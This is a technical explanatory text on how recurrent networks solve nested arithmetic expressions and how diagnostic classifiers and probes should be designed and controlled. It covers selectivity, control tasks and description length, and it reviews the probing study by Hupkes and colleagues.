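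The training task was to decide which of two expressions had the larger value, or whether they were equal. Six of the eight TreeRNNs were right 98 to 99 per cent of the time on expressions with up to nine numbers, and the other two did no better than chance. Hupkes and colleagues trained a small extra network to turn the TreeRNN's vectors into numbers so that they could compare it with the recurrent networks. The best TreeRNN generalised to long expressions better than the best GRU. It had more trouble with deep expressions, but the direction of branching made little difference.

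Hupkes and colleagues could read the operation itself off the weights by splitting the formula into three steps, which they call project, sum and squash:

- **Project.** Each matrix moves its input to a new position. The vectors for the 21 integers lie along a diagonal in no obvious order. The left and right matrices send them to two lines at nearly right angles to each other, on which the numbers are in order. The operator matrix sends plus and minus in roughly opposite directions.
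- **Sum.** Adding the three projections and the constant gives a point near one of the axes. A plus puts it near the horizontal axis and a minus near the vertical one.
- **Squash.** One coordinate of this point is already between -1 and 1, and the other is well above 1. The tanh function pushes the large one down to about 1, and the small one still carries the value.

A simplified version with invented weights shows how this adds or subtracts. It stores every number as a hundredth of its value, so 2 becomes 0.02. The left matrix turns a value $a$ into $(a, a)$, and the right matrix turns $b$ into $(-b, b)$. Their sum, $(a - b, a + b)$, contains both possible answers. The operator and the constant then add a large number, here 3, to the coordinate holding the unwanted answer. For ( 2 - 3 ), the sum is (-0.01, 0.05), the minus changes it to (-0.01, 3.05), and tanh turns that into roughly (-0.01,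 1). The first coordinate still holds the right answer, -1, stored as -0.01, while tanh has almost erased from the second the 5 that addition would have given.

The result must also work as an input to the next bracket. In the trained network, sums lie on a vertical line, differences on a horizontal one and single integers on the diagonal, but the left and right matrices map all of them to the same two lines as before. The simplified version can do this with matrices whose output depends only on the total of the two coordinates, because (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1) both represent 5 and have the same total. Hupkes and colleagues plotted 2,000 L9 expressions and found the pattern still held. The network can in principle repeat the operation indefinitely, but each pass through tanh distorts the value slightly, which may be why deeply nested expressions cause errors.

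Like an SRN, the TreeRNN has no gates and applies a tanh to a weighted sum plus a constant. So a network doesn't need gates to add or subtract depending on the operator. The TreeRNN does have two advantages over an SRN. It receives the order of operations, and its unfinished results are stored unchanged outside the network until the formula uses them. An SRN has to keep everything in 15 units, which change with every new symbol.

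### What gates might add

One likely benefit of gates is a stronger training signal for early symbols, which fades quickly in an SRN. There, each step back through the sequence multiplies the error signal by

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\,U$$

where diag puts the values $1 - h_t^2$, one for each unit, on the diagonal of a matrix. These values are at most 1 and get close to 0 when a unit saturates. The first and last symbols of an L7 expression are 24 updates apart. If each update shrank the signal to 80 per cent of its size, about 0.5 per cent would remain. In a GRU, the corresponding expression has an extra term, $\mathrm{diag}(z_t)$, which comes from the part of the old state that the update gate preserves. With a gate value of 0.98 throughout, this term alone would pass on about 62 per cent of the signal.

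In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They trained simple networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights, to decide whether strings belong to various artificial languages. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500. In one language, the network only had to remember whether the string began with a 1. The simple networks averaged 80 per cent accuracy and the LSTMs 94 per cent, although the best network of each kind scored 100. In another language with a long-range dependency, the simple networks could represent the solution, but they rarely learned it from a training signal at the last symbol alone and needed an additional signal at every symbol.

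The other likely benefit is selective overwriting. Only nine of the 33 symbols in an L9 expression change the running total, so a unit that stored it should keep its value for the other 24. A GRU can do this by keeping the unit's update gate near 1 except when a number arrives, which the gate could detect from the current symbol alone. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of gate in a new recurrent design. Its gate depends on the input but not on the old state, and a tanh update does the computing. In the journal article, Hupkes and colleagues left open what the gates in the arithmetic networks did, so both benefits remain unconfirmed there.

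### Counting, memory and precision

Formal studies of recurrent networks examine which tasks an architecture could perform with the best possible weights. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, studied networks that read one symbol at a time and store numbers with limited precision. They showed that an LSTM can count without any fixed limit, while a GRU or an SRN with tanh cannot.

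The difference comes from how the two gated designs update their memory. An LSTM can fully open its input and forget gates at the same time, which lets it keep all of its old memory and add 1 to it. A GRU has a single update gate, so the more it adds of the new value, the less it keeps of the old one. Its units therefore stay between -1 and 1. A GRU can represent a count within that range, but it has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values, and with limited precision it eventually runs out of distinct numbers.

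Weiss and colleagues found the same difference in ten-unit networks trained to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM generalised well up to 256 of each. The GRU wrongly accepted strings with one extra b once there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range. On a random test set, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87 per cent. Plots of the LSTM's memory showed units counting up and down, but the GRU's units had no clear interpretation.

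This result can't explain what happened with nested sums. It separates the LSTM from the GRU and SRN, but on sums both gated networks did well and only the SRN did badly. The tests also don't require unlimited counting, because L9 expressions have at most eight levels of brackets and totals between -90 and 90. Weiss and colleagues do establish that a GRU can do anything an SRN of the same size can, because fixing the GRU's gates at suitable constants turns it into an SRN.

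Even counting would not be enough for sums of unlimited depth, because a deep expression can have many stored signs in any combination. Ten signs have 1,024 combinations, and each extra sign doubles the number. The number of states that a fixed set of counters can reach grows far more slowly with input length. Weiss and colleagues note that simple counting machines also fail on palindromes, which likewise require recalling a sequence in reverse.

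The order in which a network reads an expression also affects how much it has to store. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, proved this for a class of tree-shaped problems that includes logical formulas. With the inputs in the best order, a recurrent network needs a hidden state that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, but some orders require one that grows in proportion to the size. They define the "memory rank" of a tree as the smallest stack that suffices under the best order. Fully left-branching and fully right-branching trees both have a memory rank of 1. A right-branching sum is therefore no harder in itself than a left-branching one, and the GRU struggles with it because it has to read from left to right. This fits the results for the TreeRNN, which works from the inside out and handles both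 directions about equally well. A network using the cumulative strategy doesn't have to store separate results, but it still has to store the signs.

Bounded units become a bigger problem when numbers grow. Turcu and Fatehi (2024), in *Computational journey from numerical cognition to arithmetic ability*, trained recurrent networks to add two numbers and then choose the correct sum from two options. The networks did well on numbers like those in training but poorly on others, even when the training included explicit feedback on the sum. According to Turcu and Fatehi, this happened because the networks had not learned addition itself and their bounded units could not represent arbitrarily large values. Networks without the squashing function learned to add and generalised very well. The tests on nested sums barely assess this kind of generalisation.

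### Recurrent networks without a squashing step

Recent research has returned to these questions because of linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models such as Mamba. These networks leave out the tanh between one state and the next, which lets a computer process many symbols in parallel during training. Leaving it out can also limit what the networks can compute, and right-branching sums give a simple example. The mode in such a sum depends only on whether the number of minuses so far is odd or even (its parity). Suppose a linear network stores the mode in one unit as 1 or -1, and each symbol multiplies this unit by some factor. A minus has to multiply it by -1, which is impossible if the design allows only positive factors.

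With many units, the eigenvalues of a matrix take the place of these factors. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear networks with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues cannot compute parity. These networks also cannot compute right-branching sums of every length, because the answers would reveal the parity. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that such limits also depend on how the computer stores numbers. With floating-point numbers, a state-space model with only nonnegative factors cannot keep a count that restarts after every two steps, or any other even number, but with unsigned integers it can. Older claims conflict over whether recurrent networks can compute anything or only what a finite-state machine can, and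 Nowak and colleagues attribute this to different assumptions about arithmetic.

Classical networks such as the SRN and GRU avoid this limit on parity because they apply a non-linear function at every step. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes how these networks can represent the current situation in the hidden vector and apply each change in turn. Some linear networks can do the same if the input controls a sufficiently rich matrix. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) proves that putting the non-linear functions only between layers is not enough in general, however many layers there are.

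Mishra and colleagues trained networks to track the order of three objects through a series of shuffles. After training on sequences of 128 shuffles, a GRU was at least 99.5 per cent accurate on sequences of up to 512. Gated DeltaProduct, a linear network, was nearly perfect up to 256 and then deteriorated, even though it can represent a perfect solution in theory. Linear networks can do better on related tasks. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear network that allowed negative eigenvalues learned to follow shuffles in Python code and generalised reliably, though the code only occasionally revealed the current order. The paper also provides evidence that linear networks struggle when some of the changes are uncertain, because they then have to rescale their probabilities non-linearly.

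### What training finds

In the results of Butoi and colleagues, SRNs did not reliably learn solutions they could represent. On parity, at least one SRN scored 100 per cent on strings of up to 500 symbols, so the architecture can represent a solution that works at these lengths. But with the best training objective they tried, SRNs averaged only 71 per cent, compared with 90 for LSTMs.

Simple networks also did well on two tasks that resemble parts of the arithmetic task. In checking the results of calculations modulo 5 without brackets, they averaged 100 per cent and the LSTMs 98 per cent. In checking whether two kinds of brackets matched, up to three levels deep, they averaged 95 per cent and the LSTMs 91 per cent. These networks were far larger than the 15-unit SRNs, and neither task requires a precise total inside nested brackets. Still, the results make it unlikely that SRNs are generally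 incapable of keeping a running total or following brackets.

An easy test can make a network look better than it is. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) reports that LSTMs did worse at recognising counting and bracket languages when the incorrect strings were closer to correct ones. Networks still scored above chance when training changed only their final classifier.

Training may even move a network away from a perfect solution. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM with three hidden units by hand to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. It made no mistakes on strings with up to 1,500 of each letter. The best LSTM they trained on the same task first failed at 73. They measured the training objective around the perfect network and found that slightly different,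 less correct networks scored better. Standard penalties on large weights did not change this. The perfect network became the optimum only when the objective also counted the bits needed to write down the weights, which favours simple values such as 1 or 2/5.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the test to six languages, including one of nested additions such as ( ( 1 + 1 ) + ( 1 + 1 ) ). The task was to predict the next symbol, not to work out the sum. They started from perfect networks and used an evolutionary search to improve their score on the training objective. With the standard penalties, the search found networks that fitted the training data better but predicted new nested additions 1.0 to 1.4 per cent worse than the best possible score. With no penalty, the figure was 7 per cent. Ordinary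 gradient training also damaged the perfect networks in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could apply it.

A similar experiment could show why the SRNs fail on nested sums. Someone could try to build a 15-unit SRN that gets L9 right and then train it further on the original data. If no such network existed, size would be the obstacle. If one existed but training made it worse, the training objective would be the problem. If it stayed accurate, the most likely explanation would be that training from random weights rarely reaches the solution, and this is the problem gates should help with most.

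## Training a diagnostic classifier and controlling for what it learns itself

The gated networks generalise well enough that it makes sense to look for a strategy in their hidden states. Hupkes and colleagues did this with their most accurate GRU. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run it on many expressions, one symbol at a time.
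3. After each symbol, store the hidden state along with the value that the strategy's pseudocode gives at that step. A nine-number expression yields 33 of these pairs.
4. Fit one classifier to all the pairs, with the same weights for every step of every expression.
5. Test the classifier on new expressions, separately for each length and for left- and right-branching expressions.

Each target needs its own classifier, so testing the two results and the cumulative mode requires three, which all take the same hidden states as input.

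Using the same weights at every step makes the test demanding, because the classifier can decode the running total throughout only if the hidden state encodes it in the same form after the second symbol as after the thirtieth. The researcher should also split the data by expression, not by step. The running total changes at no more than nine of the 33 steps, so neighbouring steps often have the same target and similar hidden states. Splitting by step would put some of these in the training data and others in the test data, so the test would consist largely of near-copies of training examples.

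The result is a number, so the natural linear model is linear regression:

$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Fitting chooses the 15 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the mean squared error, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2$, where $y_t$ is the target at step $t$ and $N$ is the number of pairs. The mode has only two values, which calls for logistic regression:

$$p_t = \sigma(v \cdot h_t + c)$$

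Here $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the mode is minus. With $m_t = 1$ for minus and $0$ for plus, fitting minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \bigl[m_t \log p_t + (1 - m_t)\log(1 - p_t)\bigr]$$

The classifier predicts "minus" when $p_t$ is above 0.5, which happens when $v \cdot h_t + c$ is positive. Hupkes and colleagues describe their classifier only as a simple linear model, so the loss functions given here are the standard ones and may differ from theirs. Either model has 16 parameters to fit, and running a network over its own 15,000 training expressions would supply 183,000 pairs.

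### Why the classifier is linear

Because the GRU's output layer is linear, the final answer has to be linearly decodable, and Hupkes and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect the same of intermediate values. This is an assumption, since later updates could convert a value into linear form. It also doesn't apply to the gates, whose values affect the network only after a multiplication and a non-linear function. A more complex classifier might suit the gates better, but Hupkes and colleagues warn that it might infer features that the network never uses.

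For example, suppose a network has read `( 5 - ( 2 -` and stores the two operators in separate units without combining them. The mode is plus if the operators are the same and minus if they differ. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four operator combinations right, while a classifier with a hidden layer can get all four. Its perfect score would be misleading because the classifier, not the network, would have computed the mode.

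Instead of training a classifier, one could apply the network's own output layer to the hidden states in mid-expression. Its weights are already fixed, so it could not learn to compute the running total. But if the network stores the total in a different combination of units until the end of the expression, the output layer would miss a total that a trained classifier would find.

### What each score hides

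Hupkes and colleagues score the results by mean squared error, the mode by accuracy, and the match between predicted and target sequences by Pearson's correlation, $r$.

Squared error depends on how widely the target values spread. If every way of bracketing is equally likely, always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 170 for the running total in L9 but only 92 for the bracket value, because the current bracket usually covers fewer numbers than the running total. A classifier with an error of 46 would remove 73 per cent of that error for the running total but only 50 per cent for the bracket value. The usual remedy is to report this percentage, known as $R^2$, which is one minus the classifier's error divided by the error of the best constant guess. This also helps when comparing lengths. Always predicting 0 for the running total gives an error of only 44 in L2, so a classifier's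 error can rise with length even if its $R^2$ stays the same.

A classifier's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For the mode, that answer is "plus". If plus and minus operators are equally likely, always answering "plus" is right at 80 per cent of the steps in L2 and 59 per cent in L9. The L9 figure is 76 per cent for left-branching expressions (L9L) and 55 per cent for right-branching ones (L9R). An accuracy of 80 per cent would therefore be no better than this baseline in L2, poor in L9L and fairly good in L9R.

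Pearson's $r$ measures whether two sequences rise and fall together, regardless of their scale. In ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the running totals after the four numbers are 5, 3, 6 and -1. Predictions of 2.5, 1.5, 3 and -0.5 have a correlation of 1 with these targets, although each prediction is half its target. Adding 10 to every prediction would not change the correlation. A high $r$ therefore shows that the classifier follows the shape of a sequence, but a low squared error is needed to show that the values are right.

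### Untrained networks and the input alone

A classifier's good score doesn't show that the network learned the information in training, because any recurrent network, even one with random weights, carries traces of the symbols it has just read. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted linear probes for parts of speech to the two LSTM-based layers of ELMo and to an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Accuracy was 97.2 and 96.6 per cent on the trained layers and 96.3 per cent on the untrained network.

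Part of the explanation is that a probe can get most answers right from the words alone. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also replaced ELMo's layers with random ones and tested how well a probe could label phrases by grammatical type. It scored 86.4 per cent on the trained first layer, 77.6 on the random one and 75.9 on the word vectors alone. The random layer therefore added less than two points to the word vectors' score, while the trained layer added more than ten.

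For sums, the equivalent is to fit the same classifier to several GRUs with fresh random weights. Their gates would start near 0.5, so each step would directly carry over about half of the old state, and about 3 per cent would remain after five symbols. An untrained GRU should therefore have some information about the last few symbols and little about earlier ones.

A second baseline leaves out the network and predicts the target from the last few symbols. It matters more for the recursive strategy. The bracket value is 0 after an opening bracket, and if a number comes next, it equals that number through the following operator. In L9, the last two symbols determine the bracket value at 17 of the 33 steps on average, but they don't determine the running total beyond the start of an expression. A moderately good score for the bracket value might therefore reflect only a short memory for symbols,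 which could not explain a good score for the running total late in a long expression.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by learning the task itself. They devised control tasks, which have the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task but arbitrary answers. For parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might always be a preposition. A language model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

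$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one learned the random tags almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

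Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Selectivity on the untrained network was 20.6, whereas accuracy alone would have suggested that ELMo's second layer had hardly gained anything from training. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

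Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to using the control task as one. Each word in the control task has a single tag, unlike real words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes by selectivity then means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

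*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting a language model scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper found the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the network cannot encode random labels. A network that represents word identity already contains all the information needed to work out those labels, so a high control score may not be entirely due to the probe.

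Memorisation is a much smaller risk for classifiers trained on the arithmetic networks because they have far fewer weights. The classifiers for sums have 16, while a linear probe that chooses among 45 tags from ELMo's 1,024 units has about 46,000. The more relevant risk is that the classifier computes the running total itself, as a weighted sum of traces of the individual numbers, when the network never added them up.

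### A control task for sums

Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes creating one by assigning every word a random label, then relabelling the whole dataset accordingly. Applying this literally to sums would give each of the 25 symbols a random value. It would test only whether the classifier can recognise the current symbol, which does not help in predicting a running total.

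A better control would keep the structure of the running total and randomise its contents. The researcher shuffles the values of the 21 integers, so that 5 might count as -3 and 2 as 8, and then applies the cumulative strategy with the new values. Brackets, operators and signs work as before. For ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), one such shuffle gives:

| Number just read | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
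| Real running total | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 |
| Shuffled value | −3 | 8 | 1 | −6 |
| Control running total | −3 | −11 | −10 | −4 |

The control total changes at the same kind of steps as the real total and has the same spread over many expressions, but computing it wouldn't help the network with its task. If the classifier assembles totals from traces of the input, it should do about as well on the control as on the real total, but if it reads a total that the network has computed, it should do well only on the real one. Selectivity would be the difference between the $R^2$ for the real total and the $R^2$ for the control.

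A random shuffle will usually have some correlation with the true values. A classifier that read only the real total, and read it perfectly, would explain 5 per cent of the control total's variance on average, so the researcher should pick a shuffle with no correlation or average over many shuffles. The control can also be run on untrained networks. Their symbol vectors are random, so the real and control totals should be equally readable on average, and a larger gap between them in the trained networks would have to come from training. *Probing via Prompting* warns that a high control score would be ambiguous. It could mean that the classifier does the adding, or that the network stores so much about each number that many different totals are readable.

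A similar control for the mode would have plus reverse it and minus leave it unchanged. This control mode is the opposite of the real mode inside one open bracket whose operator the network has already read, the same inside two such brackets, and the opposite again inside three. A classifier that reads only the real mode therefore can't follow the control mode through an expression with varying depth. Left-branching expressions never have more than one such bracket open at a time, so the control would be too easy to be useful on them.

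A classifier can also get some answers right from position alone, because the mode is always plus for the first two symbols of an expression and after the last one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem in language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will lead to success on a task, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scores probes by how often they rank a successful state above a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the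 other. A researcher could similarly shuffle the modes of different sums among steps with the same position and expression length.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message. Bob doesn't have the fitted probe, so the message must also give him the information he needs to reconstruct it.

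One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any compression. Both of them then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and refit. The total length is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{t \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probability that a probe fitted to all the blocks before block $j$ gives to the correct label. For the mode, $K$ is 2, so the first ten labels would cost ten bits. If the classifier then gave the correct mode a probability of 0.9 each time, every further label would cost 0.15 bits. If it was still guessing, each would cost a full bit. A pattern that the probe learns from a few examples therefore produces a short code.

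The other way is to send the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the number needed to send the labels given those weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and fitting produces the distribution $\beta$. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, so this code favours simple probes.

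Results for ELMo's word vectors show why code length can be more informative than accuracy. A large probe scored 93.7 per cent on real parts of speech and 96.3 on random tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the code took 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. When the labels were sent in blocks, it took 173,000 and 302,000. Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code for the real tags was always shorter.

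Description length would probably add little to the original experiment with sums. Sixteen weights take very few bits to encode compared with many thousands of labels, so the code length would mainly reflect how well the classifier fits. Description length would be more useful for comparing a linear classifier with a larger one, because the larger one's extra weights would add to its code length.

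### The information-theoretic objection

The argument of Pimentel and colleagues that the most accurate probe is always the best starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much a network's state reveals about a target. No one can compute it directly, but any probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T; R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the target, $R$ is the network's state, $H(T)$ is the initial uncertainty about the target, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average number of bits the probe needs per label. If plus and minus are equally common, the initial uncertainty about the mode is one bit. A classifier that needs 0.3 bits per label shows that the state contains at least 0.7 bits about the mode, and one that needs 0.1 raises the bound to 0.9. The state contains the same amount of information in both cases, so the better classifier gives the closer estimate. Hewitt and Liang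 asked whether an accurate probe shows that the network encodes a structure or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues answer that there is no difference between the two in terms of information.

In place of control tasks they propose control functions, which remove some of the information from the network's state. The target stays the same, and the measure of interest is the gain:

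$$G = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R))$$

Their control function $c$ keeps only the identity of the current word. BERT's vectors provided at most 12 per cent more information about the grammatical relations between words than this control did. The input-only baseline for sums works the same way, with a $c$ that keeps only the last few symbols.

In theory, removing information can't make a target easier to predict, so the gain can never be negative. In the experiments, however, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative in several languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT's vectors needed 0.36 bits per word, while the probe on ordinary word vectors needed only 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the probes having to learn from limited data. Real probes are therefore sensitive to how easily they can extract the information, even when the aim is to measure only how much there is. *An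 information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in the estimated gain is the difference between how far each probe falls short of a perfect one, so it is small only when both fall short by about the same amount.

Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a legitimate goal and recommend that future research define it more rigorously. Description length is one such definition. Another counts only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. Xu and colleagues formalised this second definition in 2020, and Hewitt and colleagues later extended it. For sums, ease of extraction is what matters, because a powerful enough probe could recover the values of both strategies.

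### Information that the task does not need

Even an accurate, selective and simple probe can find information that plays no part in the network's answers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this in networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences almost as well as it could with networks trained on mixed tenses. For one LSTM-based design, the probe scored 78 per cent, compared with 80 per cent after mixed-tense training and 50 per cent for guessing.

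Much of this information came from the networks' word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the scores fell to 63 and 64 per cent. These scores were still above chance, and whether tense was useful still made little difference. The arithmetic networks also started from random symbol vectors, so they began with no information from earlier training.

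In another experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c at a random later point in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded less of this information and did the main task equally well. The sizes ranged from 10 to 600 units, so the 15-unit arithmetic networks are near the bottom of the range, where incidental information is least likely to be encoded. The size of the probe made no consistent difference, so choosing a linear classifier doesn't solve this problem.

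The same idea suggests training 15-unit GRUs on expressions that contain only addition, which they can solve without computing the value of any bracket. If a classifier could still read bracket values better from these GRUs than from the last few symbols, its score would indicate how much of this information a GRU keeps when the task doesn't require it. A classifier would have to score higher on a network trained on the full task before the result counted as evidence for the recursive strategy.

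Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. A network may encode a value without using it, but it can hardly use a value it doesn't encode. A low score from a linear classifier doesn't establish that the value is absent, however, since the network may encode it non-linearly. To find out whether the network uses a value, researchers have to change the network's activations and see how its answer changes.

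### Current standards and the original study

Researchers still disagree about what a probe should measure, but they agree more about what to report. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that will do, with control tasks, a comparison with random representations, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits. They suggest using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity. They treat probing mainly as a source of hypotheses for other experiments to test, and warn against concluding from a low score that a network doesn't encode something. They also cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who add to the concern about powerful probes by showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement an arbitrary algorithm.

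Hupkes and colleagues meet some of these standards by using a linear classifier, breaking down its scores by length and branching direction, and testing two rival targets on the same hidden states. Hewitt and Liang cite this work as an example of careful task design. Comparing the targets is a partial control, because a classifier that could assemble values from traces of the input might do so for both. The targets aren't equally difficult, but the differences identified here favour the recursive strategy. Bracket values have a smaller spread, which lowers their squared error, and they are easier to work out from recent symbols, so neither difference could explain a better score for the running total.

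The article reports no results for untrained networks, no input-only or majority-class baseline, and no control task. It also doesn't give the number of expressions used to fit the classifiers or explain how the data were divided. Control tasks and description-length probing did not exist when it appeared, but majority-class baselines were already common, and Gelderloos and Chrupała had reported one in 2016. The most important omission is a comparison with an untrained GRU, because without it we can't tell how much of each score is due to training the network. The classifiers had only 16 numbers to fit, so they could hardly have memorised their targets.

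## What the classifiers showed: a running total, not a stack of results

The classifiers predicted the running total (the cumulative result) from the best GRU's hidden states generally accurately, even on long expressions. Their predictions of the current bracket's value (the recursive result) had larger errors at most lengths. Hupkes and colleagues tested them on every length up to L9 and on the fully left- and right-branching sets. A real difference can appear only from L3 upwards, because the two strategies give the same result at every step of an expression with one or two numbers.

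The classifier for the cumulative mode was correct at 98 to 100 per cent of steps in expressions up to L5 and at 93 per cent of steps in L9 expressions. Always answering "plus" would be correct at about 59 per cent of L9 steps, so the classifier made about a sixth as many errors as that baseline. It got the mode wrong at about two of the 33 steps in an average L9 expression.

Hupkes and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write in their conference summary that the mode "plays no role in the recursive strategy", because a network using that strategy stores all the signs that determine the mode. But a linear classifier cannot multiply those signs together, so it could read the mode only if the network had already done so. A readable mode therefore still favours the cumulative strategy.

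Hupkes and colleagues also compared predicted and target sequences over 5,000 L9 expressions. The correlation was 0.95 for the cumulative result and 0.52 for the recursive one.

### What the two correlations mean

A correlation of 0.52 looks like partial success for the recursive strategy, but a network with no stack of results could produce it. Suppose the hidden state held only the running total, $T$. A classifier trained to predict the bracket value, $R$, could then do no better than the correlation between the two targets. If every way of bracketing is equally likely, and all steps count together, this is

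$$r = \frac{E[TR]}{\sqrt{E[T^2]\,E[R^2]}} \approx \frac{45.6}{\sqrt{170 \times 92}} \approx 0.36$$

The 170 and 92 are the mean squares of the two results in L9. The numerator comes entirely from steps where no operator is pending between the current bracket and an earlier result, so $T$ and $R$ are equal. An average L9 expression has about 11 such steps. At the other 22, the current bracket is as likely to count negatively as positively, so the products average to zero.

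If the state held both the running total and whatever the last two symbols reveal about the bracket value, a classifier with access to both would reach a correlation of about 0.53. The recursive classifier's result is therefore about what one would expect from a cumulative network that remembers two symbols.

The running total is clearly present in the network, but the classifier recovers it only approximately. The correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10 per cent of the total's variance unexplained. Given the spread of totals in L9, the typical error is at least 4, compared with 13 for always predicting 0.

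### Reading a trajectory plot

A trajectory plot shows how a prediction develops over a single expression. The symbols are on the horizontal axis, a dashed line shows the target after each symbol, and a solid line shows the classifier's prediction. If the solid line runs parallel to the dashed one, the prediction is off by a constant amount. If it follows a few symbols behind, the classifier can read the information only after a delay.

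Hupkes and colleagues plotted two randomly chosen L9 expressions. One was ( ( ( -9 + 0 ) + ( 6 + ( -8 - 7 ) ) ) + ( ( -3 + -1 ) - ( 6 - -2 ) ) ), which equals -30. Just after each number, the targets are:

| Number just read | −9 | 0 | 6 | −8 | 7 | −3 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | −9 | −9 | −3 | −11 | −18 | −21 | −22 | −28 | −30 |
| Bracket value | −9 | −9 | 6 | −8 | −15 | −3 | −4 | 6 | 8 |

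The running total changes only at numbers, rising at the first 6 and falling at every other number. The bracket value also changes between numbers. It returns to 0 at four of the opening brackets, and after the 7 it goes from -15 to -9 and then to -18 as brackets close. The cumulative classifier tracked the running total much more closely than the recursive classifier tracked the bracket value.

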